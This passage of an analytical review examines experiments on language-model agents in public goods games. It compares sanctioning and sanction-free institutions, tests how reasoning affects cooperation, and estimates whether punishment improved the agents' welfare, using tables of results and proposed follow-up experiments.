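Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game to check that the results did not depend on particular numbers. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, the clearest example of cooperation, and o1-mini, the clearest example of defection. They ran each variation once per model, compared with five runs for the baseline.

| Version of the game | Llama joined SI | o1-mini joined SI | o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer |
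|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.6% | 28.0% | 69.3% |
| Multiplier 1.2 instead of 1.6 | 99.0% | 26.7% | 76.2% |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 100.0% | 12.4% | 90.5% |
| Punishment costs 1, removes 1 | 100.0% | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Punishment costs 3, removes 3 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 81.9% |
| Endowment of 10 instead of 20 | 100.0% | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Endowment of 40 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 81.9% |
| Community-project story | 100.0% | 28.6% | 45.7% |

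In every version of the game, Llama agents joined the SI in at least 99 percent of choices and contributed between 86 and 95 percent of their tokens. The contrast with o1-mini is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular game setting.

Llama agents joined the SI every time in both punishment variations, even though an enforcer there spends as much as the target loses. In the standard game, the target loses three times what the enforcer spends. Removing the 15.4 tokens that a free rider gains in a group of seven would therefore take at least 16 tokens instead of six. Agents that weighed the cost of enforcement against its effect should find this SI less attractive, or at least hesitate to join. Llama's consistency suggests that the name or idea of the institution attracts its agents more than the terms do.

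The o1-mini results vary more across parameter settings. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 returns 0.36 tokens to the giver for each token contributed, instead of 0.23, and makes cooperation worth more to everyone, yet o1-mini agents joined the SI less and free rode more. When each punishment token took less from the agent punished, they joined a little more often. A single run isn't enough to tell whether these changes are real effects or chance, so any explanation would be speculative.

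The results for different endowments should be compared with care because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the free-rider limit at 5 tokens, which is half of an endowment of 10 but only an eighth of an endowment of 40. Agents who split the 10-token endowment evenly therefore counted as free riders. This may explain why Llama had free riders (6.7 percent) only with that endowment.

The community story called the SFI the "Independent Group" and the SI the "Accountable Group", and invited agents to think about what was best for themselves and possibly for the community. If anything, this should have pushed agents towards the SI. In that run, o1-mini's free riding fell by about a third, but it still avoided the SI, choosing it almost exactly as often as before.

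### The second endowment

Because the prompts are unclear about the second 20 tokens, an agent might believe that only SI members receive them and join the SI for that reason alone. It could correct the mistake by looking at SFI members' earnings, but only if someone had joined the SFI. No o3-mini-medium agent ever did, and neither did any agent in at least three of the five Llama runs, so these agents never saw an SFI payoff. In these groups, which had the highest SI shares, a misunderstanding in round 1 could have lasted for the entire game.

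The o3-mini-medium agent may have stayed in the SI partly for the extra tokens. In one explanation, from round 8, it gave "the availability of Stage 2 tokens" as an additional reason to stay, calling them a safety net in case free riding emerged. It may simply have meant that it could use the tokens to punish. The Llama agent's printed reasons mention deterrence and rewards but not extra tokens.

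The problem would make the SI look better than it was, so it can't explain why o1-mini agents avoided the SI. But it weakens the evidence that Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini-medium agents chose the SI for its enforcement. A short rerun with a prompt that states both endowments in the same sentence would settle the question.

### Newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the choice between the SI and the SFI with newer models, though several 2026 experiments test parts of the problem.

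*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. When agents played only once and had no mechanism to support cooperation, all six models, reasoning or not, defected throughout. The models of early 2025 contributed far more readily, but they also played a different kind of game, since a single round gives an agent no chance to influence anyone's later behaviour.

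Other experiments measured how agents used a punishment stage. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents used punishment in a median of 97 percent of runs and spent a median of 2.5 points per agent per round on it. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84 across 11 models). Two small models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never punished, and their contributions never changed. The correlation does not show whether punishment drove contributions down or agents punished more because contributions were falling. In either case, the mild, reward-heavy sanctioning seen in early 2025 is not a fixed trait of language models.

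*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that agents punished the wrong members and that the punishment stage did not increase cooperation in models of any size tested. Retaliation doesn't explain the mistargeting, because the models with the most mistargeting already showed it in round 1, before anyone had been punished. The paper treats this as a secondary result that needs replication, but it resembles the case of the o1-mini agent that lost more than 40 tokens in its first round for an ordinary contribution. If current models punish this way, an agent that leaves the SI may be responding sensibly to badly aimed punishment, and its departure would not show that it objects to enforcement itself.

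*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer to institutional choice, with public goods games in which agents elect managers. However, the agents compete for power within one group and cannot move to another.

Tewolde and colleagues found that capable models cooperated most when they could choose to use a mediator or a contract, and less with repeated play or reputation. A mediator acts for the agents that delegate their decisions to it, based on how many do so. A contract that agents agree on transfers payments between them depending on what they do. Neither requires a member to decide, after seeing a free rider, whether to spend its own tokens on punishment. An agent that stays out of the SI might still sign a contract, and a game that offered all three options could show whether it avoids enforcement in general or only enforcement by its peers.

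## Whether reasoning makes agents leave the sanctioning institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that reasoning training is a major reason some agents leave the sanctioning institution (SI). They say the abilities that help a model with other tasks lead it to make individually rational choices that hurt the group, such as avoiding enforcement. A summary of their paper, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports an "increased tendency to escape regulations" in reasoning models.

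The averages give some support to the claim that reasoning makes agents leave the sanctioning institution (SI). Agents running on the four traditional models joined the SI in 89 percent of their choices, compared with 58 percent across the five reasoning settings. But the two groups overlap, because GPT-4o-mini (59 percent) joined less often than o3-mini-high (70 percent) and o3-mini-medium (100 percent). The traditional model has the higher SI share in 15 of the 20 possible pairings of a traditional model with a reasoning setting. If the two labels were assigned to the nine settings at random, a result at least this favourable to the claim would occur about one time in seven (calculated from the published shares).

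Comparing o3-mini at its three reasoning-effort settings comes closest to varying reasoning within one model. The SI's share rises from 43 percent at low effort to 100 percent at medium, then falls to 70 percent at high, though the high setting has only one run. The claim that reasoning drives agents out of the SI predicts that the share should fall as effort rises. The mean contribution rises with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 to 12.6, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

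The models also differ in much more than reasoning. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, while the traditional ones come from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Among OpenAI's models, the gap in SI share is 20 points instead of 31. Every agent also had to write out reasons for its choices and was told to reason deeply when choosing an institution. The study therefore compares short written reasoning with long trained reasoning, and has no condition in which agents answer without reasoning first.

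### The same game with and without reasoning

A better test changes the reasoning and keeps the rest of the model as similar as possible. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) did this in two ways. Its title comes from a 2012 study that found that people who decided faster were more generous. Later experiments with people have had mixed results.

Li and Shirado first gave GPT-4o a public goods game with four players and a single decision. Each player has 100 points and either contributes or keeps all of them. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributed point returns half a point to the giver. Li and Shirado didn't prompt the model to maximise its own points.

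GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered without a chain of reasoning. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 percent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by 57.7 percent. The reflection result is harder to interpret because the prompt included the instruction to "consider the outcomes", which directs the model to the payoffs. Asking a model to answer again may also make it change its answer, whatever the first one was.

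In the game with two institutions, GPT-4o also wrote reasons for every decision, and it never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. So written reasoning alone does not make GPT-4o free ride in every public goods game.

Li and Shirado then compared ten models from five companies in six games, with 100 trials for each model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, which double when transferred. In the dictator game, a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none. The table shows results for three cooperation games and two punishment games, first without reasoning and then with it.

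| Models compared | Contributed, public goods | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Share given, dictator game | Punished own partner | Punished for a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% | 50% / 42% | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash-Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% | 47% / 30% | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 49% / 28% | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |
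| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% | 41% / 32% | 92% / 74% | 97% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 64% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 10% | 96% / 57% | 100% / 59% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all 15 comparisons. This is much stronger evidence than the SI shares, but the size of the effect varies enormously. Claude and Qwen provide the cleanest comparisons because each is a single model tested with extended thinking off and on. Turning it on eliminated Qwen's contributions in the public goods game and reduced Claude's by 6%. The effect of reasoning evidently depends on how a company has trained the rest of the model.

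The order of the options may exaggerate the differences. In the games with two options, "Option A" was always the cooperative or punishing choice, and Li and Shirado list randomising the order as future work. A model that tends to pick the first option would appear both generous and willing to punish, and reasoning might simply weaken that tendency. Option order can't fully explain the differences, because giving also fell in the dictator game, which has no options to order, though it fell by less in most model families.

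### Paying to punish

The punishment games are more directly relevant to enforcement. In one, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. In the other, it has seen one player take points from another. In both, it can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the offender, a better rate than the SI offers.

With reasoning, models from all five families punished their own partner less often. Punishment on behalf of a third party fell sharply in three families and rose slightly in DeepSeek and Claude. In the ultimatum game, a player can refuse an unfair offer but then gets nothing. The lowest offer the models would accept fell with reasoning in the same three families and rose in DeepSeek and Claude.

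An agent that will not pay to punish may still want to belong to a group where others do, which would make it a second-order free rider. Li and Shirado's results thus suggest that reasoning could reduce the number of punishers in the SI, but they don't show that it would reduce its membership.

DeepSeek-V3's decisions in the one-round game poorly predicted its choice of institution. It contributed in only 23 of 100 trials of that game, but in the game with two institutions it joined the sanctioning institution (SI) in 98 percent of its choices and always gave more than 5 tokens.

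In Li and Shirado's third experiment, groups of four agents played for ten rounds, with every mixture of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of only o1 agents cooperated about 20 percent of the time, while groups of only GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a high rate. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5 percent and ended below 50. The GPT-4o agents contributed less as they played alongside o1, and the o1 agents contributed somewhat more. After ten rounds, the GPT-4o groups had 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups had 740. These totals fit the payoff rules if they count only the points a group gained beyond what it would have had if every agent had kept everything, which is 4,000 at most.

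The GPT-4o agents in the mixed groups could not leave. If there had been a second institution, they might have moved there and kept cooperating, as the contributors in the 2006 experiment did.

### When the return comes late

Joining the SI resembles an investment, because early members usually lose tokens before they benefit from cooperation. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) studies this kind of problem in a game where a group must make contributions it cannot recover before anyone gets a return. It compares Qwen2.5-7B, which it describes as strong at reasoning, with Llama3-8B, which it describes as strong at following instructions. The Qwen agents drifted into free riding and their groups stagnated, while the Llama agents kept contributing until the project became profitable.

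The paper attributes the difference to Qwen's rationality, but comparing two small models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The models differ in training data, size, and how their makers tuned them to respond to users, and any of these could affect how readily an agent contributes. Neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here. A fairer test would compare one of them with a copy given added reasoning training, in the same game.

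The other findings are more useful for institutional choice. Agents cooperated more, and more steadily, when they could exchange specific numerical commitments, but vague slogans helped little. External incentives could fail during the costly first phase, and mixed populations were more likely to get through it than uniform ones. The seven copies of o1-mini were a uniform population with no way to communicate, and they faced a heavy punishment in round 1.

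### Newer models

Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas whether or not they reason before deciding. They suggest that models without reasoning may now learn from other models' reasoning during training. If so, switching reasoning off removes only part of its influence.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, and its thinking version did so 26.5 percent of the time. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash line. Every reasoning model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues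 tested came from OpenAI, so the effect they found for reasoning may be partly due to the company.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, also has less uniform effects than the GPT-4o results suggest. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought in four models. The larger models did not make the self-interested moves when they answered directly. Chain of thought changed this in some cases but not others.

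Reasoning may even raise cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, with non-reasoning models. In one of its games, the harmony game, cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The reasoning models always cooperated in this game, while the non-reasoning models sometimes failed to. The reasoning models also tended to give more weight to how their partner was playing.

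Nobody appears to have tested the same model with reasoning on and off in the game with two institutions. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that reasoning made many models from 2024 and early 2025 less generous in games with a single decision. At least three processes could explain that result or the departures from the sanctioning institution, and each would need a different experiment to test.

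### Better calculation of self-interest

On this explanation, models already aim mainly to increase their own payoff, and reasoning helps them work out how. In a one-round public goods game, that means keeping everything. The explanation fits the drops in cooperation that Li and Shirado measured, and also the harmony game, where the same calculation leads to cooperation. It also fits Affonso's ten-round games, in which Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1, more than half the time through round 9, and never in round 10, when nobody could retaliate.

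It is less clear that better calculation should make an agent leave the SI. If everyone cares only about their own tokens, agents earn the same in both institutions, 40 tokens a round. If some members punish, a free rider has a reason to avoid the SI, but an agent can earn 52 tokens a round there by contributing if the group reaches full cooperation. An agent that calculates well would leave only if it expected cooperation in the SI to fail, or expected members to punish contributors too.

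A model's reasoning can also be selfish without serving its own interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything, and helping unconditionally was better than any attempt to trade. OpenAI's o3 nevertheless withheld help, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". Li and Shirado suggest that such habits may arise because reasoning techniques grew out of work on contests such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models carry this outlook into games where everyone can gain. This explanation is speculative, but it differs from the claim that models act selfishly because they calculate well.

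To test the explanation, researchers could group one agent with six scripted players whose behaviour makes the better choice clear. Four of them stay in the SI, contribute everything, and give a total of seven punishment tokens to anyone who contributes less. The other two free ride in the sanction-free institution (SFI). Under the payoff rules, the agent earns 52 tokens by contributing everything in the SI, 44.6 by contributing nothing there, and 40 by free riding in the SFI. In a second version, the four players give the agent a total of ten punishment tokens whatever it contributes, so it can earn at most 35.6 in the SI. An agent that calculates well should join the SI in the first version and leave it in the second, and should do so more reliably with reasoning on. If an agent avoids the SI in both versions, it is doing so for some other reason.

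### A goal the prompt never stated

A reasoning model may also take the prompt as an instruction to maximise its own score. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, but their prompts emphasise payoffs and ask for the "best strategy". Models trained on problems with a correct answer could easily treat such a prompt as a scored test.

Agents do supply goals of their own. In one of Li and Shirado's five-step trials, GPT-4o's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned. The Llama agent that assumed the same goal still contributed everything. An agent's behaviour therefore can't be predicted from this assumption alone, although longer reasoning gives the agent more opportunity to follow the assumption through.

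In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, larger models' reluctance to play selfishly depended on how the game was presented, not on its payoffs. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project, o1-mini free rode less but joined the sanctioning institution no more often than before. That single run suggests that wording affects an agent's contributions more than its choice of institution.

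The experiment would test one model with reasoning on and off under each of three prompts, which tell the agent to maximise its own tokens, tell it to maximise the group's tokens, or state no goal. If reasoning mainly changes how a model interprets the prompt, the gap between reasoning on and off should appear when the prompt states no goal and disappear when it states one. If reasoning mainly improves calculation, a gap should remain even when both versions are told to maximise their own tokens, because the version without reasoning will make more mistakes.

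Tewolde and colleagues have run half of this experiment. They told every agent to maximise its own points, and Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning. The prompt-reading explanation predicts this result, but a one-round game may also be too easy for reasoning to improve the calculation. The same model still needs to be tested without a stated goal.

### Learning from an early punishment

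The third possibility is that agents leave the SI because of what happened to them there. For example, one o1-mini agent left after losing more than 40 tokens in round 1. As a group, o1-mini agents left the SI over time, which an initial dislike of enforcement would not explain by itself. Llama agents were rarely punished, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed in the SI if they had had the same experience.

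Past experience can't explain the one-round results, because those agents had no earlier rounds to learn from. The o1-mini departures may therefore have a different cause from the selfish choices that Li and Shirado observed, even though both look like effects of reasoning.

Other work confirms that what an agent remembers can change how it plays. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four games for 500 rounds and found that access to a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. When cooperation declined, the models' reasoning also focused less on the future. The effect doesn't depend on reasoning, though, because the models were similarly sensitive to memory when they answered without reasoning. In that condition, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in one game jumped between almost 0 and 100 percent as the length of the history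 changed.

Llama-3.3-70B's agents almost always chose the SI in the main study. In *The Memory Curse*, the same model without reasoning cooperated at least 99.5 percent of the time in the public goods game at every history length. A bad first round in the main study might not have changed its agents' choices either, in which case the difference between Llama and o1-mini would come from the models rather than from first-round luck.

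Researchers could test whether the early punishment explains the departures by swapping the agents' histories. They would give a Llama agent the o1-mini agent's record of round 1, including the punishment, and give an o1-mini agent a record of a first round in which the others rewarded it. They would have to remove the written reasons from both records, since those could pass on one model's attitude to the other. Each agent would then choose an institution for round 2. If Llama left and o1-mini stayed, the early punishment would explain the departures, and a sanctioning institution that allowed no punishment in its first round might have kept its members.

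## Whether sanctions make model populations better off

Keeping agents in the sanctioning institution (SI) only makes sense if they are better off there, which requires that sanctions raise contributions and that the increase is worth more than the tokens punishment destroys. With people, both conditions usually held by the end of the game. With language models, two comparisons from 2026 cast doubt on the first condition, and the payoffs published by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues can be used to check the second.

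### A punishment stage that lowered contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, tested groups of four agents over ten rounds, with and without punishment. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member, for a multiplier of 1.6, as in the game with two institutions. In the punishment condition, each agent could then assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cost the sender 1 token and took 3 from the receiver. The agents all ran on Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

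The table shows average contributions in the last round. The human figures come from earlier experiments with people.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
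| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The draft gives no margins of error for these changes, and the smallest ones could easily be due to chance. But all six models fell far short of the human increase.

Much of the contrast between people and models comes from the condition without punishment. There, people's contributions had fallen to 3.0 tokens by the last round, while the models still gave between 8 and 16. With punishment, people gave 15.2 tokens in the last round, not much more than the 7B model's 13.6. Contributions in these model groups generally stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, so punishment had no decline to prevent. It could still have raised contributions, since the 32B agents kept 12 of their 20 tokens in the last round, but the punishment stage did not lead them to give more.

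### Whom the agents punished

Punishment deters free riding only if it falls on free riders. The draft measures this by how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. The figure was 0.62 points for the 1.5B model, 0.54 for the 7B and 0.41 for the 14B, so in these groups agents that contributed more were punished more. It was close to zero for the 0.5B and 3B models, and −0.25 for the 32B model, which mostly punished low contributors.

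In a group of four, an agent loses a net 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes. At the 1.5B model's slope, each contributed token also attracted punishment worth about 1.9 tokens, so agents lost far more by contributing with sanctions than without. At the 32B model's slope, each contributed token avoided 0.75 tokens of punishment, which made contributing slightly profitable. (Both punishment figures are calculated from the published slopes.) The 32B agents' contributions still did not rise, so poorly targeted punishment doesn't explain why punishment failed for the largest model.

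Retaliation doesn't explain why some of the smaller models punished generous agents. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 in all six models. The 7B model began by punishing low contributors and later shifted to punishing high ones, but in the 1.5B and 14B models the tendency to punish generous agents was strongest in round 1.

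The draft compared four names for the same sanction in four of the models to test whether the word "punishment" itself had discouraged the agents from cooperating.

| Model | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
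| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

No name consistently produced the highest contributions, though "punishment" did in three of the models. The draft concludes that the cost of the sanction, rather than the connotations of the word, lowered contributions. In 15 of the 16 combinations, contributions were lower than with no sanction. But the name still mattered a good deal. In the 14B model, changing "points" to "punishment" raised contributions by 4.8 tokens, more than twice the 2.2-token difference between the games with and without deductions.

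The draft gives two caveats for its punishment results. The targeting slopes change direction between model sizes and shift substantially with the wording. The program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't extract a number from an agent's reply, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

The prompts, which the draft prints in full, raise a further problem. The prompt for the contribution decision explains the pot, the group and what members will see afterwards, but never mentions punishment. Its record of earlier rounds lists only contributions and earnings. If the punishment condition used this prompt too, agents in round 1 were told about punishment only after they had contributed, and nothing reminded them of it when they chose their contributions in later rounds. People in such experiments read about both stages before they begin. A threat can't deter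 an agent that hasn't been told about it, so the 32B model's lack of response to a sanction that made contributing profitable may be weak evidence of how it would respond to an announced one.

### The same rules with other models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* used nearly the same game, again with four agents, ten rounds, 20 tokens and punishment at three to one. It tested twelve open-weight models from several makers, and final contributions with and without punishment could be compared for nine of them. In four of those nine, contributions were significantly lower with punishment, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment, or 10.6 tokens.

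This is better evidence than one model family can provide. But the correlation between heavy punishment and falling contributions is harder to interpret because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, which never punished, also gave exactly the same amount in every run of the ordinary game. They are a poor control group because they might not have reacted to punishment even if they had used it.

Most models also had little room to improve. People give about 15 percent of their endowment in the last round of this game without punishment. Eight of the 11 models with complete data gave more than three quarters, and four of those gave at least 97 percent. For these eight models, a punishment stage could do little except lower contributions. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined as people's do, ending at zero, so sanctions had the most room to raise them.

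The median spending of 2.5 points per agent per round was also large compared with any possible benefit. The welfare identity applies here too, because the multiplier and the price of punishment are the same. At 4 tokens a point, this punishment cost 10 tokens per agent per round, while moving from no contributions to full contributions raises each agent's payoff by only 12. Sanctions would have had to raise contributions by 16.7 tokens to offset this cost, which is more than the increase of about 12 tokens seen in humans.

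Both studies tested the 7B and 14B sizes of Qwen 2.5, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on details of the set-up. Without punishment, the 7B model ended at 15.6 tokens in one study and 9.6 in the other, and the 14B model ended at 12.5 and 15.8. These gaps of three to six tokens, under the same payoff rules, are larger than the two-token effect of punishment in either size. In a different game, tested in the benchmark, reversing the order of two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The studies' agreement that punishment fails to help therefore deserves more weight than the exact size of any fall.

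Neither study covers the strongest current models. The benchmark used models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, with the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning switched off. Its only reasoning-trained model did not complete the public goods runs. It is still unknown whether a frontier model of late 2026 would target its punishment better or respond to punishment more as people do.

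### Studies in which punishment helped

Two other studies report that punishment supports cooperation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents share a lake instead of a pot. Each round, an agent decides how hard to fish, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock. The stock then regrows, fastest when the lake is half full. Each agent has to consume a fixed amount every round and starves if it runs out. The agents never see a payoff formula, so they have to infer the effects of overfishing from what happens.

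After fishing, agents can take a loss to punish one another. They also see how well others have done and can imitate the successful ones. Each round, they propose and vote on a common rule about how much to catch. The simulation ends when the fish stock collapses or an agent starves.

Gupta and colleagues first ran this simulation with ten simple rule-based agents that did not use language models. When they switched punishment off after round 15, cooperation declined and the fish stock ran down faster. When the fish regrew at a moderate rate, heavier penalties generally prolonged survival, though not every increase did.

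They then replaced the rules with seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They kept punishment on in all of these runs and removed the opportunity to imitate, the vote, or both. Populations survived 16.2 rounds on average with both removed, compared with 21.0 in the reference runs. They survived 27.1 rounds when only imitation was removed. Gupta and colleagues write in their introduction that punishment and social learning can bring about cooperation in different language models, but only the rule-based runs tested punishment separately. The language-model runs are evidence that a shared rule helps. It was especially useful to the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which in most conditions needed only the vote to cooperate stably.

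Survival is also an incomplete measure of welfare. In the version where fish regrew quickly, populations of smaller models that started with instructions to be altruistic sometimes caught too little and starved. Punishing agents for exceeding an overly strict catch limit would have made such a population worse off.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) studied the diner's dilemma, in which diners who split a restaurant bill each choose between a budget meal and a more expensive one they prefer. Eight language-model agents in two groups ordered, paid, and decided whether to scold those who had chosen the expensive meal. Scolding reduced the utility of both the scolder and the scolded agent, usually more for the scolded agent.

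The researchers wrote one of four strategies into each agent's prompt:

- A cooperator-punisher always orders the budget meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same and also punishes diners who fail to punish.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, and cooperates from then on.

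After each meal, an agent compared its utility with that of a randomly chosen agent. The further behind it was, the more likely it was to adopt the other agent's strategy. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that explicit punishment caused a cooperative norm to emerge, whatever mix of strategies a population had.

Punishment was almost certain to raise cooperation in this set-up, because three of the four strategies always cooperate and the fourth, by definition, starts cooperating once punished. The result shows that language models can carry out such strategies when a prompt describes them, but not that an agent with no assigned strategy would respond to punishment by cooperating.

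### How the design changes the result

In the studies where punishment helped, the researchers had settled in advance whom agents could punish, how agents would react to punishment, or both. A rule-based agent in the fishing simulation inspects another agent at random and can punish it only for exceeding the common limit, so it never punishes restraint. In the diner's dilemma, the prompts specify both who deserves punishment and how a reluctant cooperator reacts to it. The public goods experiments left both decisions to the models, and most of the Qwen agents handled them badly.

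Punishment can also spread cooperation through imitation. When agents copy whoever is doing best, punishment makes free riding less profitable, so fewer agents copy it. This can happen even if no punished agent understands why it lost tokens. The Qwen agents could not see what the others earned, so they could change their behaviour only by interpreting their own results and the others' contributions.

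A common standard probably matters too. Agents that have voted on a catch limit know what counts as a violation, while agents in the public goods games had no such standard. The non-binding requests that helped people in Fehr and Williams's experiment might also help language models, and would take only one extra prompt per round.

Finally, the games differ in what happens without enforcement. Fishing populations tend to collapse, which sanctions could prevent, while most models in the public goods games keep contributing.

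An experiment in which the program decides whom to punish could show whether the problem is that agents punish the wrong members or that they don't respond to punishment. The program would assign seven punishment tokens to any member who contributed less than 15 tokens, and the contribution prompt would announce this rule. If contributions rose, the agents would be able to respond to well-targeted punishment, and designers could focus on who does the punishing. Better punishers wouldn't help if contributions didn't rise. Repeating the experiment without the announcement would show how much of the Qwen result was due to the threat being unannounced.

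### What punishment cost in the game with two institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not report how many punishment tokens their agents gave, only how often the agents punished relative to how often they rewarded. As with the human groups, the number of tokens can be estimated from the welfare identity by subtracting actual earnings from $40 + 0.6\,C$, where $C$ is the mean contribution, and dividing the result by 4.

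The table applies this calculation to the averages that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues published. The fifth column spreads the punishment over the whole population, and the sixth spreads it over SI members only, since nobody else could punish. The last column shows the share of the gain from contributions that was lost to punishment. A share over 100 percent means the agents would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished.

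| Model | Mean contribution | Earnings if nobody punished | Actual earnings | Implied punishment tokens per agent | Implied tokens per SI member | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 34% |
| o3-mini-low | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 33% |
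| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 37% |
| o3-mini-medium | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 84% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 105% |
| o3-mini-high (one run) | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 140% |

GPT-4o agents contributed 5 tokens less than Llama agents but earned 1.2 tokens more a round. Contributing less reduced their earnings by 3.0 tokens a round, but they lost only 0.2 to punishment, compared with 4.4 for Llama agents. The difference in earnings is well within the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o populations are better off. The comparison does show that ranking models by contributions, which puts Llama far ahead, is a poor guide to welfare.

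In two of the nine settings, o1-mini and o3-mini-high, agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens a round that they earn when all of them free ride. The shortfall for o1-mini is too small to distinguish from zero. Agents in the o3-mini-high setting fell short by 3 tokens a round, though this comes from a single run. They ended up with the least of all nine settings, even though they contributed more than agents at the lower reasoning settings.

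The estimates also suggest that enforcement was not always as mild as the ratio of punishments to rewards implies. SI members running on GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o3-mini-high gave an estimated 3 to 4 punishment tokens per round over the whole game, about as many as people in the seven European labs gave in their first round, before they cut back.

These estimates are based on averages and need some caution. For o3-mini-medium, the published earnings per round don't quite match the published total over 15 rounds, which implies 0.9 punishment tokens per agent instead of 1.3. Llama's figure is also surprisingly high for a population without free riders, and one of its agents remarked in round 13 that nobody had used punishment. Given Llama's published ratio of 0.06 punishments per reward, the figure would mean that each agent also gave about 18 reward tokens a round, nearly its whole allowance.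 That is possible, but the ratio may count decisions instead of tokens, or agents may have lost tokens in some other way that the calculation counts as punishment. Llama's earnings also varied a good deal between runs, so one or two runs with heavy punishment could have lowered the average. The complete logs would show which explanation is right.

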